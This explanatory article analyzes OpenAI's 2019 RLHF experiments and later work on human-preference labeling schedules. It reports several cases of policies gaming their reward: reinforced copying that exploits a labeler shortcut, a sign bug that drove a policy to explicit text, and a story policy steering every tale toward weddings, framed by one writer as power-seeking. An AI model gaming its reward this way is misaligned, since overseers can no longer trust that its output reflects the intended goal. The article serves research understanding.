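The printed samples include three continuations by each model for each of three random excerpts. Seven of the human-trained sentiment policy's nine continuations mention a smile, and none of the initial model's do. In another excerpt, a woman rises calmly to face a man named Gunnar. The initial model's continuations include a refusal to fight, an ultimatum and an apology, while people smile in all three of the trained policy's. Labelers were instructed to judge only mood, so nothing in their instructions discouraged happy turns that the story hadn't set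 up.

For the same scene, the policy trained with the review classifier produced "I love this. I love this whole room." This sounds more like a hotel review than a novel, which makes sense because the classifier had learned from Amazon reviews. The 77% win rate suggests that the classifier was a poor substitute for people's idea of a happy story, even though it scored every episode and so gave its policy far more feedback.

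The printed continuations for descriptiveness mostly describe bodies. A character crouches with "her eyes wide in the moonlight", another wrinkles her nose, and a man's fingers dig into a woman's arms. The samples contain little about places, sounds or smells.

### Why 5,000 choices were enough

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that one-time labeling may have worked as well as live labeling because the style tasks need so little data. They cite a 2017 study by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, which found that a model trained to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

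This fits the fact that the reward model started as a copy of the initial model, which had been trained on a large amount of fiction and presumably already distinguished cheerful scenes from grim ones. The labels only had to teach it to score cheerful scenes higher. The policy also had little to learn, since the initial model could already write about a smiling constable and training only had to make such sentences more frequent.

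The same reasoning helps explain why noisy labels were good enough. When labelers make unrelated mistakes on different excerpts, the mistakes partly cancel, while the preference for happy text appears throughout the data. Labels collected only once also captured the difference between happier and less happy texts, because the initial model's outputs already included both. Summarization was harder, and the group found it important to keep collecting labels during training for that task.

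The figure of 5,000 includes repeated answers, because 5% of the questions went to five different labelers. If that rate held exactly, 5,000 answers would cover only about 4,200 different questions. The figure leaves out the quality-control questions and all the work of labelers whom Scale rejected. Ziegler and colleagues say that for a short training run this extra work can easily exceed the labels themselves, although the effort of finding good workers can be spread over several tasks.

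### Rebuilding the released code

OpenAI released code for the version with one-time labeling, along with some of the human labels. The code works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, although the labels compare texts from the larger model. In October 2023, Huang, Liu and von Werra published a new implementation on the site of the machine learning company Hugging Face. Its learning curves on the two style tasks nearly matched those of the original code.

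They first had to get the original code running for comparison. Part of OpenAI's training text had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar public datasets, which may have affected performance. The code also depended on an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, and they could run it only on a machine with eight V100 graphics processors, each with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Padding is one of several details of the original implementation that are easy to get wrong in newer libraries. It adds filler tokens to shorter excerpts to match the length of the longest, so that a program can process them together. GPT-2 has no padding token, and programmers often use its end-of-text token instead. OpenAI used a number outside the model's vocabulary, hid the filler from the model and renumbered the positions of the real tokens, so the filler did not affect the probabilities of the real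 text. Training uses those probabilities to compute the KL penalty.

The 2019 code always sampled 24 tokens, even if the model produced an end-of-text token earlier. OpenAI's 2020 code stops at that token. Hugging Face's library also does this by default, so Huang, Liu and von Werra had to switch it off to match the 2019 code.

To apply the period rule, the code looks for the first period at or after position 16, replaces everything after it with padding, and scores the shortened text. If there is no such period, it overwrites the score with −1. A period before position 16 therefore does not end a continuation, which is why some of the printed samples contain two or three sentences.

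Huang, Liu and von Werra also think they found a mistake in the original. The program ran as eight parallel processes, each with its own random seed so that it would write different continuations, but all eight shuffled the dataset with the same seed.

Matching the learning curves is good evidence that the 2019 training procedure can be rebuilt from the paper and the code. But confirming that people prefer the results 88% or 86% of the time would require new human comparisons, ideally with several training runs of the larger model.

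### The reversed reward

While revising its code, the group introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues report that a policy trained with the bug quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The instructions told labelers never to choose explicit text, so the reward model had learned to give it very low scores, and the reversed sign turned the lowest scores into the highest.

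According to the paper, reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the text stayed fluent because the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. It is not obvious why this helped, since reversing the penalty alone would reward the policy for drifting away from normal English. The paper gives no formulas for the bug, so the explanation below is a reconstruction.

"The reward" in this passage probably means the whole quantity that the policy maximizes, with the penalty included. Reversing all of it, and then reversing the KL term a second time, gives

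$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{intended:}\quad & r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\\
\text{everything reversed:}\quad & -r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\\
\text{KL term reversed again:}\quad & -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line rewards both low scores and distance from the initial model, so it leads to gibberish. The controller would make this worse, because it would increase β as the KL divergence rose above its target, and this would increase the reward for drifting further. In the third line, the policy is still rewarded for low scores but is again penalized for unnatural text.

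Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose β is 0.5, and four texts have the scores and log ratios in the table.

| Text | Score r | Log ratio | Intended | Everything reversed | KL term reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy sentence | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Ordinary sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit sentence | −2 | 3 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −31 | 31 | −29 |

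The happy sentence scores highest under the intended reward formula. Gibberish scores highest when every term's sign is reversed, and the explicit sentence scores highest when the KL term is then returned to its normal sign.

"The reward" could instead mean only the reward model's score r. Reversing r alone would give −r − β KL, which favors fluent text, and reversing the penalty as well would give −r + β KL, which favors gibberish. Both results contradict the paper's account, so the first reading is more likely.

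The authors were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, could have prevented it by letting any labeler stop a training run that had gone wrong. This would require live labeling, or at least someone regularly reading new samples.

Ziegler and colleagues found the bug remarkable because its result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They published no samples or learning curves from the run, but their account is firsthand. The bug also shows that the KL penalty keeps text fluent even when the rest of the objective is wrong, so fluent output doesn't show that a policy is learning the intended behavior.

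*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a popular retelling, casts the networks as characters and presents the original GPT-2 as a safeguard against gibberish. This simplifies slightly by leaving out the extra training on books.

### Stories that ended in weddings

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper, told another story about a sentiment policy at OpenAI. It appears in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus on the discussion site LessWrong. Mode collapse is when a model strongly favors a few outputs where many would be reasonable.

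In this account, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT policy too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy's text eventually described a wedding party. The story usually led to the wedding in a sensible way, but in at least one case the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

The evidence for this is weak. Janus retells the story as an anecdote from Christiano, introduces it with "something like this", and gives no samples, date or training settings. It isn't clear whether the reward model had learned from people or from a classifier. The researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and, as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. Janus also corrected the post's main claim, which was about a different model, text-davinci-002, after learning that OpenAI had probably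 not trained it with RLHF, but that correction doesn't affect the wedding story.

The behavior is at least plausible. A reward model might predict with more confidence that weddings are happy than that other pleasant events are, and so score them slightly higher. The reward applies to each text separately, so only the KL penalty counts against a policy that ends every story the same way. The formula for the best policy implies that a small advantage in reward has a large effect when that penalty is weak. The many smiles in the published samples could be a much milder form of the same tendency.

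Janus suggests that the section break may be an example of power-seeking, because it frees the policy from the constraints of the earlier text and leaves more options open. If so, the policy should use such breaks more often when a story offers no short, believable path to a wedding, and more often still after further training. A simpler explanation is that novels contain section breaks followed by new scenes, so a model trained on books already gives them some probability, and reinforcement learning would make a break more likely whenever it led to a higher-scoring text. Both explanations predict more breaks in stories that are far from a wedding, so finding this pattern wouldn't be enough to decide between them.

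## Summarization with live labeling in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues expected summarization to need new labels throughout training. The policy, again the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, summarized news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The group cut each article or post to at most 500 tokens, and the policy wrote up to 75. A rule like the period rule in the style tasks kept summaries from stopping mid-sentence. The group showed labelers only summaries with a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, and cut each one at that break. During reinforcement learning, a summary without a line break in that range got a fixed score of −1.

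### Why labels go out of date

A reward model trained only on labels collected once will face distributional shift, which means it has to work on data unlike its training data.

Suppose the initial model's better summaries usually contain names and dates. The reward model learns to score names and dates highly, which does little harm at first. The policy then learns to fill its summaries with names and dates, including invented ones. No labeler has compared summaries like these, so nothing in the training data lowers their scores. With live labeling, people would see and reject them, and the next reward model would score them lower.

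The KL penalty reduces this problem by keeping the policy near the initial model, while live labeling is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes.

### The labeling schedule

Before each run, the group chose a function l(n) for the number of labels they wanted before the nth episode:

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here N_r⁰ is the number of labels before training starts, N_r is the total by the end, and N_π is the number of episodes (2 million). If N_r⁰ and N_r are equal, the second term is zero and the schedule becomes one-time labeling.

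For example, with 10,000 initial labels and 60,000 in total, the schedule requires 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500 labels halfway through the run. At that point n/N_π is 0.5, so the bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

| Share of episodes completed | Labels required |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 25% | 31,875 |
| 50% | 47,500 |
| 75% | 56,875 |
| 100% | 60,000 |

Most of the labels therefore arrive early. The first tenth of this run needs 9,500 new labels and the last tenth only 500. Early labels are also useful for longer, because every later reward model trains on them.

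Training paused if fewer than l(n) labels had come back. To keep the labelers supplied, the group sent out another batch of questions whenever it had sent fewer than l(n) + 1,000 in total. In the example, it would have sent at least 48,500 questions by the halfway point.

According to OpenAI's post on the study, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy generated the text. The policy kept training in the meantime, so even live labels were for text from a slightly older version of it. In the example, 1,000 labels correspond to about 20,000 episodes at the start of the run and 40,000 at the halfway point, or 1% to 2% of the whole run. As a rough indication of how many people had to work at once, labelers would answer about 2,000 questions an hour if 1,000 were always waiting and each was answered after half an hour. At that rate, the 50,000 live labels would take about 25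 hours.

The group trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during the run, at evenly spaced values of l(n). Each time, they started again from the initial language model with a new random linear head and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. If they had kept training the old reward model on all the labels, they would have trained it on the earliest ones up to 20 times and risked overfitting.

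Retrainings that are evenly spaced by label count are not evenly spaced by episode. If the retrainings in the example are 2,500 labels apart, the first comes after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. After the last retraining, the policy would train against a fixed reward model for more than a fifth of the run.

The group also sent out validation questions at a constant rate. Each had two texts from the initial model and two from the current policy, and the answers showed how often people preferred the policy's texts. Ordinary questions compared texts from a single version of the policy. The group added the validation answers to the reward model's training data, and the reported label totals, such as 60,000, include them.

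### Live labels against one-time labels

To test whether live labeling was worthwhile, Ziegler and colleagues also trained one summarizer per dataset on 60,000 one-time labels. They compared it with the summarizer trained on 60,000 live labels on 1,024 test articles or posts, with three labelers for each. They also trained live models with 15,000 and 30,000 labels. The table gives each model's ROUGE score, averaged over three variants of the measure, and how often the 60,000-label live model beat it.

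| Model | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Lost to 60,000 live, Reddit | Lost to 60,000 live, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 live labels | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |
| 60,000 one-time labels | 11.1 | 25.6 | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 live labels | 11.0 | 27.0 | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 live labels | 10.1 | 29.6 | 79% | 47% |

People preferred the live model's summaries to the one-time model's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its table of results.) If the three votes were independent, a single labeler would have preferred the live model about 60% of the time. Live labeling also raised ROUGE scores by about 3 points on news but by almost nothing on Reddit.

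The paper adds that the one-time model often wrote inaccurate summaries, and OpenAI's post says that one-time labeling "performed poorly". The one-time model still had higher ROUGE scores than the initial model, with 25.6 compared to 20.6 on news and 11.1 compared to 10.6 on Reddit.

Both the paper and the post say that live labeling was "necessary to achieve the best results on summarization". The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. If the two summarizers were equally good, chance would be very unlikely to produce a result of 64% or 65% over 1,024 texts, so labelers did prefer these particular live models. It is less clear whether the labeling schedule made the difference. In a footnote on the ROUGE gap, Ziegler and colleagues say that training runs vary considerably, that repeating runs with human labelers is expensive, and that the gap may be "largely noise".

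The other live runs show how large this variation could be. On Reddit, the model with 30,000 labels beat the one with 60,000 on 60% of posts. On news, the model with 15,000 labels beat the one with 60,000 on 53% of articles and had a higher ROUGE score. More labels from the same procedure should not make a summarizer worse, so these reversals probably come from differences between runs or in label quality. The ROUGE scores of the three live news models span 2.6 points, not much less than the 3.2-point gap between live and one-time labeling.

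The results favor live labels on both datasets and by both measures. This is some evidence for the method, but showing that live labeling is necessary would take several runs of each schedule. Repeating the live runs would cost much more, because each one produces its own texts and needs its own labels, while a single set of one-time labels can be reused for any number of runs.

Two other features of the experiment make the result hard to interpret. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so live labeling may have done better partly because it trained the policy more thoroughly on this preference. The one-time labels also had the same fast turnaround as the live ones, so the experiment didn't test one-time labels collected slowly, with careful checks.

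### Why the group gave up live labeling

Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop using live labels in future work, even though they thought live labels were necessary for their best results. One reason was that labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran together in one distributed system, which was much more complicated than three separate programs. Development was slow, and a bug in any part would break the whole training process.

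Debugging was also awkward because the group couldn't easily work on one part at a time. To investigate a reward model, they often trained it separately on stored labels, then went back to the live system until the next problem came up.

The most serious problem was label quality. Scale AI had to do significant work to adapt its quality checks to such short delays. Even then, quality was hard to maintain over a long run, and the group often noticed a decline only after the run had ended. By the time Scale identified a bad labeler, some of their answers might already have gone into a reward model. A later reward model could leave them out, but the policy would already have trained on the faulty scores.

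Live labeling also weakened one of the checks on labelers. Scale's test questions used texts from the initial model, so labelers could not tell them from the real questions at the start of a run. As the policy changed, its texts began to look different from those in the test questions, so a careless worker could in principle answer only the test questions carefully. This problem does not arise with one-time labels, because every text comes from the initial model.

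Live labeling had also caused problems with the group's earlier 1-to-10 grades, because labelers' standards drifted as the policy changed. If summaries improved during a run and labelers became stricter, a 7 near the end would mean a better summary than a 7 at the beginning, but the reward model would have to score them equally. Choosing the best of four texts from the same version of the policy largely avoids this, because a stricter standard applies to all four.

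Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data quality probably limited their results, and that live labeling had made the data worse. Because quality control was difficult, they wrote, they failed to notice that labelers were mainly checking for copying.

### Collecting labels in batches

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed batched labeling as a middle ground between collecting labels during training and collecting them all beforehand. In the first batch, people compare outputs of the initial model. In each later batch, they compare outputs of the model from the latest training run.

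A batch of labels can take days instead of half an hour, which leaves time to find bad workers before anyone uses their answers. The researchers can also improve the reward model without running the rest of the system. Human labels are expensive, so there will never be many of them, which means that retraining the reward model on all of them in each round takes little compute. But the reward model can become outdated during a run, and nobody corrects it until the next round.

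Batches also leave time to choose which texts people should compare. The human choices serve only to train the reward model, which is ordinary supervised learning. Ziegler and colleagues point out that any active learning method, in which a program picks the examples most worth labeling, would therefore work with outputs of the latest policy. The program might pick texts the reward model is uncertain about, or texts unlike those already labeled.

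As a precedent, they cite *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), in which Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook trained a small network to answer questions and learn from a teacher's reactions. Li's team first used a scripted teacher and varied how many questions the network answered between updates. The number made little difference to accuracy, both on questions about movies and on questions about very short stories in which people move between rooms.

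They then tested batches as large as the whole dataset. The network answered every question, trained on the teacher's reactions until it stopped improving, and then answered a new batch. One learning method trained the network to imitate rewarded answers. Its accuracy rose from 74% after the first round to 98% after the sixth on a version of the story task in which the teacher rewarded only half of the correct answers.

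Another method, which learned to predict what the teacher would say, was unstable. Its accuracy was 100% after the third round, 30% after the fourth, 100% after the fifth and 29% after the sixth. Li and colleagues explain that once the network answered almost everything correctly, the next batch contained too few negative reactions, and the network began giving the same answers whatever the question. The batch after that again had plenty of negative reactions. Balancing the types of reaction in the training data fixed the problem, as did combining the two methods.

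Ziegler and colleagues' plan offers some protection against a cycle like this, because each new reward model trains on all the batches collected so far. But Li and colleagues' study is a limited precedent, as Ziegler and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling its dialogue setting restricted. The questions had correct answers, and there was no learned reward model that a policy could exploit. The study showed that batches were practical, but it tested repeated rounds only in simulation. It collected only one batch of reactions from real people, to 10,000 answers about movies, and learning from that batch raised accuracy from 33% to about 44%.

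### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Larger companies soon ran repeated rounds of human labeling. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a procedure called "iterated online RLHF", which was a form of batched labeling despite its name. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies.

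The researchers' reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that the training data contained too few very good replies. A trained policy could supply more, but reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so they collected replies from several versions of the policy. The newer replies were harder to tell apart. The final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons from the original data and 67% of those from the newly trained policies.

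To check that the extra rounds helped, they trained two policies with 52 billion parameters and identical settings. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of replies from earlier models. The second used the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original set, replies that a reward model had picked from several candidates, and replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

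This is better evidence than the 2019 comparison, because dataset size and training settings were equal, and the method of collecting labels was less likely to affect the result. But it doesn't isolate the value of labels on the current policy, since a third of the new mixture came from a different way of producing better replies. It also compares only one pair of training runs.

Meta used a similar procedure for its chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023). People wrote prompts and chose between two replies, and Meta collected more than 1 million of these comparisons in weekly batches. Its researchers warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of replies it has not seen, so they gathered comparisons of the latest model's replies before each new round of training. They trained five successive versions with RLHF. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)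 describes a weekly cycle as typical of both Anthropic and Meta. That is much longer than the half hour that OpenAI's live system allowed.

Meta also found a disadvantage in using only the newest outputs. The third version learned only from the best replies of the second and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the researchers added the best replies from all earlier rounds. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures. They also kept older public comparisons in the reward model's training data and saw no harm.

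### Fresh samples without live labels

In OpenAI's live system, the policy learned from texts it had just written, and people judged some of those texts during the run. Later researchers often separate these two features. With one-time labeling in 2019, PPO still trained the policy on its own new texts, but the reward model scoring them had learned from comparisons of older ones.

Many recent studies use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. The original version uses pairs collected before training, so the policy doesn't learn from texts it generates during training. In online versions, the policy generates new pairs during training, and a judge, often another model, chooses the better text in each pair.

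| Method | Texts the policy learns from | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with live labels | Its own, new | During training, on recent texts |
| PPO with one-time labels | Its own, new | Before training, on the initial model's texts |
| DPO with fixed pairs | Written before training | Before training, if people are the judges |
| Online DPO with a model as judge | Its own, new | None during training |

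A comparison of fixed and online DPO therefore tests something different from the 2019 comparison, although researchers use the words "offline" and "online" for both. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, a theoretical study by Song and colleagues found that methods like DPO need preference data covering a very wide range of possible texts to be sure of finding the best policy, while methods like PPO can manage with partial coverage. Both of OpenAI's 2019 schedules used PPO, so this result doesn't show which of them should work better.

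Researchers use a model as judge mostly because of cost. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) say in *RLHF Workflow* that collecting human feedback during training is usually infeasible for open-source groups, so they built a preference model from public datasets to judge new samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also cites the cost of frequent judgments, and uses a batch of samples generated from the policy before training starts. Even so, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says that most RLHF implementations still collect their preference data once, from fixed models.

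New texts can be generated more or less often during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the text-generating model receives the latest parameters every s training steps. With s = 1, all texts come from the current policy, and larger values make the procedure closer to training on a fixed dataset.

The benefit of fresh samples depends partly on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compares DPO on the policy's own samples with DPO on samples from elsewhere. It reports confirming its hypothesis that fresh samples help mostly on tasks with right answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. This doesn't explain the tie between live and one-time labels on the 2019 style tasks, because both of those policies trained on fresh samples.

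The quality of the samples also matters. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had learned only from example answers, on two sets of preference pairs, one with its own answers and one with higher-scoring answers from a much stronger 72-billion-parameter model. The stronger model's answers led to significantly better results. For Llama and Gemma models that had already been through fuller instruction training, outside answers worked less well than their own. A weak policy may not write enough good answers to learn from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that training on a policy's own outputs can expose ranking errors that a fixed dataset hides, but is still limited by what the policy produces.

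*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is closer to OpenAI's original concern. It retrained reward models over several rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Overoptimization, where a policy exploits the reward model's errors, tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains also became smaller. Starting each new policy from the initial model was most reliable, since policies started from a later point often failed to recover from early overoptimization. This supports the advice in OpenAI's 2019 post to go back to the original GPT-2 in every round.

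Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) made the most direct comparison of the three schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices between two replies. In the one-time version, all replies came from the initial model. In the periodic version, a form of batched labeling, they collected 25,600 choices per round, then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points. In the online version, they updated both after every 64 choices. The periodic and online versions did much better than one-time labeling.

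A fourth version also selected which replies to compare, much as Ziegler and colleagues had suggested for batches. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 replies. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which reply would win in each pair, and the program submitted the pair on which their predictions varied most for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version performed as well as one-time labeling with 200,000. The tenfold reduction in choices therefore comes from online updates and better selection of pairs together. The 1,000-fold reduction that the paper projects for 1 million choices is an extrapolation.

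Asghari and colleagues found that models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then became much worse. In their method, a reply with a predicted 70% chance of winning gets a training signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the other reply gets −0.2. Adding a small positive number to both signals prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

In these runs, a larger reward model, trained earlier on real human choices, supplied every answer in place of people and also scored the final results. The experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons can be far more useful than old ones. But the simulated answers came immediately and without careless mistakes, so the runs avoided the delays and quality problems that had led OpenAI to abandon live labeling.

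## How the 2019 summarizers learned to copy

Labelers strongly preferred the 2019 summarizers' output to human-written summaries, but they preferred copied opening sentences to both. Ziegler and colleagues compared their main models, the two policies trained on 60,000 live labels each, with the reference summaries for 1,024 test texts per dataset. Labelers preferred the model's summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the text, to the main models on 55% of posts and 60% of articles, and to the reference summaries on 97% and 89%.

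A rule that ignores what a text is about had beaten both a trained language model and the human-written reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues were worried that it beat the references. When they examined their own models' summaries, they found that most of the text was copied directly from the source.

### Whole sentences from the source

In the main models' summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% of those for news articles were exact copies of sentences in the source. Some earlier neural summarizers had a special component for copying, but GPT-2 has none. It rarely copied a whole sentence before reinforcement learning, and learned to do so from training on the labelers' choices.

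The table compares the main models with the alternatives. The copying rates come from OpenAI's post, which gives the share of new sentences. For accuracy, the authors read summaries of 30 texts per dataset and counted the summaries that made only statements the source supports. The "combined model" started from the supervised baseline and was then trained by reinforcement learning with 60,000 labels.

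| Summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit / news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit / news | Lost to the main model, Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | all, by design | – | 45% / 40% |
| Main model | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Combined model | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Supervised baseline | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Initial model | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Reference summaries | 1% / 3% | – | 96% / 84% |

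The votes follow the copying rates closely. Summaries that copied everything beat the main model, those that copied a little lost to it by a wide margin, and those that copied almost nothing nearly always lost. The clearest exception is on news, where the reference summaries copied less than the initial model's but won more votes against the main model.

The main models were selective about what they copied. Ziegler and colleagues found that the models' summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. These rates fell to 0.2% and 1.4% for texts with uninformative openings, meaning posts that began with a word such as "hi", "hey" or "okay", and articles with a colon in the first three words, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The paper calls the models "smart copiers" because they skip such preamble.

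Skipping preambles is weaker evidence of a good reward model than it seems. The initial model also avoided them, with rates of 0% and 1.0%, so the policy could have inherited this from GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues say they can't show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

### Accurate copies and false paraphrases

Copying helps keep summaries accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true in the summary. The authors judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline. (The paper's text gives 90% and 95% for the main models, but the counts work out to 87% and 97%.) The supervised models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into a claim that the source didn't make.

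In a sample of 30 texts, the difference between 26 and 8 accurate summaries is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 11 and 8 could be, so the combined model may have been no more accurate on Reddit than the supervised baseline. The count also measures only whether a summary's statements are true, not whether they are the important ones.

One of the printed Reddit examples is a long complaint about a television series that started well and declined badly in its seventh season. The reference summary goes through the seasons in two sentences and says that the seventh "sucked massively". The main model copied the passage where the writer describes enjoying the first five seasons and praises a supporting character. Everything in that summary comes from the post, but a reader would think the post recommended the series. The supervised baseline's whole summary is "10/10 would watch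 again", which contradicts the post.

Copying often works better on news, because articles tend to put their main facts first. For a story about the solar-powered plane Solar Impulse 2, the main model copied one sentence about bad weather grounding the plane in China and another about an overnight stop becoming a stay of two and a half weeks. The reference summary leaves out the weather and the length of the delay, so it isn't obvious that a careful reader should prefer it.

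### Starting from the supervised baseline

The combined model looked like the better compromise. Its average ROUGE score was 12.5 on Reddit and 31.6 on news, the highest of all the models Ziegler and colleagues trained. The supervised baseline scored 11.9 and 31.1, and the main models scored 11.2 and 28.7. On news, Lead-3 nearly tied the combined model's average and had the best score on two of the three ROUGE variants.

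Labelers nevertheless preferred the main model, which copied, to the combined model on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. The combined model paraphrased and had higher ROUGE scores, partly because supervised training had taught it to write like the reference summaries. But it was less accurate, making unsupported statements in 19 of 30 Reddit summaries and 10 of 30 news summaries.

It isn't clear why reinforcement learning led to so much less copying from this starting point, and the paper doesn't explain it. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised baseline copied at about the same rate as the initial model on Reddit and at twice the rate on news (16% compared with 8%), so the reason doesn't seem to be that training had fewer copies to reinforce.

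### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the main models' behavior. The first is that the labelers wanted accurate summaries, and copying was the easiest way to produce them.

The written instructions support this. They asked for a summary that was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own. They called a summary bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. The news instructions added that quotations had to appear verbatim in the article. Neither version told labelers to mark down copying. (The paper's main text says that labelers also had to penalize redundancy, which the printed instructions don't mention. Labelers may have learned this from the roughly 100 example comparisons that the authors supplied.)

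The initial model copied sentences often enough for training to reinforce copying. If each summary had two sentences and copies occurred independently, a labeler choosing among four summaries would see at least one copied sentence in about a quarter of the Reddit comparisons and half of the news comparisons. The initial model's summaries were accurate only 20% of the time, so a summary with a copied sentence would often be the safest choice. The reward model could learn to score copies highly, and PPO would then make them more common.

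The KL penalty did little to stop the copying. If 8% of the initial model's sentences on news are copies, a policy that keeps only those diverges from the initial model by about log(1 / 0.083), or 2.5 nats, per sentence. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 per sentence, a quarter of a standard deviation of the initial model's scores. On Reddit, where β was 0.03, the same calculation gives 0.10. These are rough figures based on average rates, but they show that the KL term, which penalized gibberish heavily in the sentiment experiment, penalized copying only lightly. This is because copied sentences are ordinary English and the initial model already produced some.

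This explanation accounts for the main models' wins over the initial model and the supervised baseline, both of which often made false statements, but not for their wins over the reference summaries. OpenAI wrote in its post that it found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers looking for accuracy and the important points should have chosen the references much more often than they did.

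### Copying as a quick check

The second explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut. Checking for a copy only requires matching the words, while checking a paraphrase means finding the relevant passage, understanding it and comparing the two. Labelers had a reason to work fast, and OpenAI's post suggests that they could save time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

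This explains why the references lost. It may also explain why lead-3 beat the main models, since a labeler can verify a copy of the first three sentences by looking only at the top of the text. On Reddit, the main model wrote new sentences 29% of the time, and a labeler using the shortcut would count those against it.

The two explanations are compatible. A conscientious labeler who isn't sure whether a paraphrase is correct has a good reason to pick the copy, which is at least safe. Because many paraphrases in the early questions were false, labelers could have learned to distrust all paraphrases, including the accurate ones in the references. Summary length, which the group examined in its 2020 study, may also have mattered.

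The shortcut is inferred from the labelers' votes, since nobody reports having watched them work. Posts with preambles could test this inference. About one in eight Reddit posts opened with a greeting or a similar word, which would be roughly 128 of the 1,024 test posts. Lead-3 copies the greeting, while the main model skips it. Labelers should have favored the main model on these posts if they cared about content, but not if they checked only for copying. Ziegler and colleagues didn't report the votes on these posts separately.

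### Who agreed with whom

The agreement rates give some further support to the second explanation. Each rate is the chance that two people pick the same text out of four.

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text wrongly attributes the 46%, like the 38% for sentiment, to authors and labelers.

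The correction matters more for summaries than for sentiment. If labelers apply the authors' standard but make more mistakes, they should agree with the authors more often than with each other, because an author's answer is less likely to be careless than another labeler's. The sentiment rates fit this pattern. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as one would expect if the labelers shared a standard that the authors didn't use. This is at most a hint, because the margins of error are large enough for chance to explain the difference, and all the summaries in this test came from the initial model, which seldom copied.

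Random disagreement among labelers calls for a different remedy than a shortcut most of them share. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), expert raters disagreed so much about how well responses handled boundaries that the intraclass correlation was 0.087. This measure is near 1 when raters give the same response similar scores and near 0 when scores depend mostly on the rater. A reward model trained on such ratings would partly learn individual raters' quirks. With more labels, unrelated quirks partly cancel, but a shared shortcut becomes clearer and the reward model learns it better.

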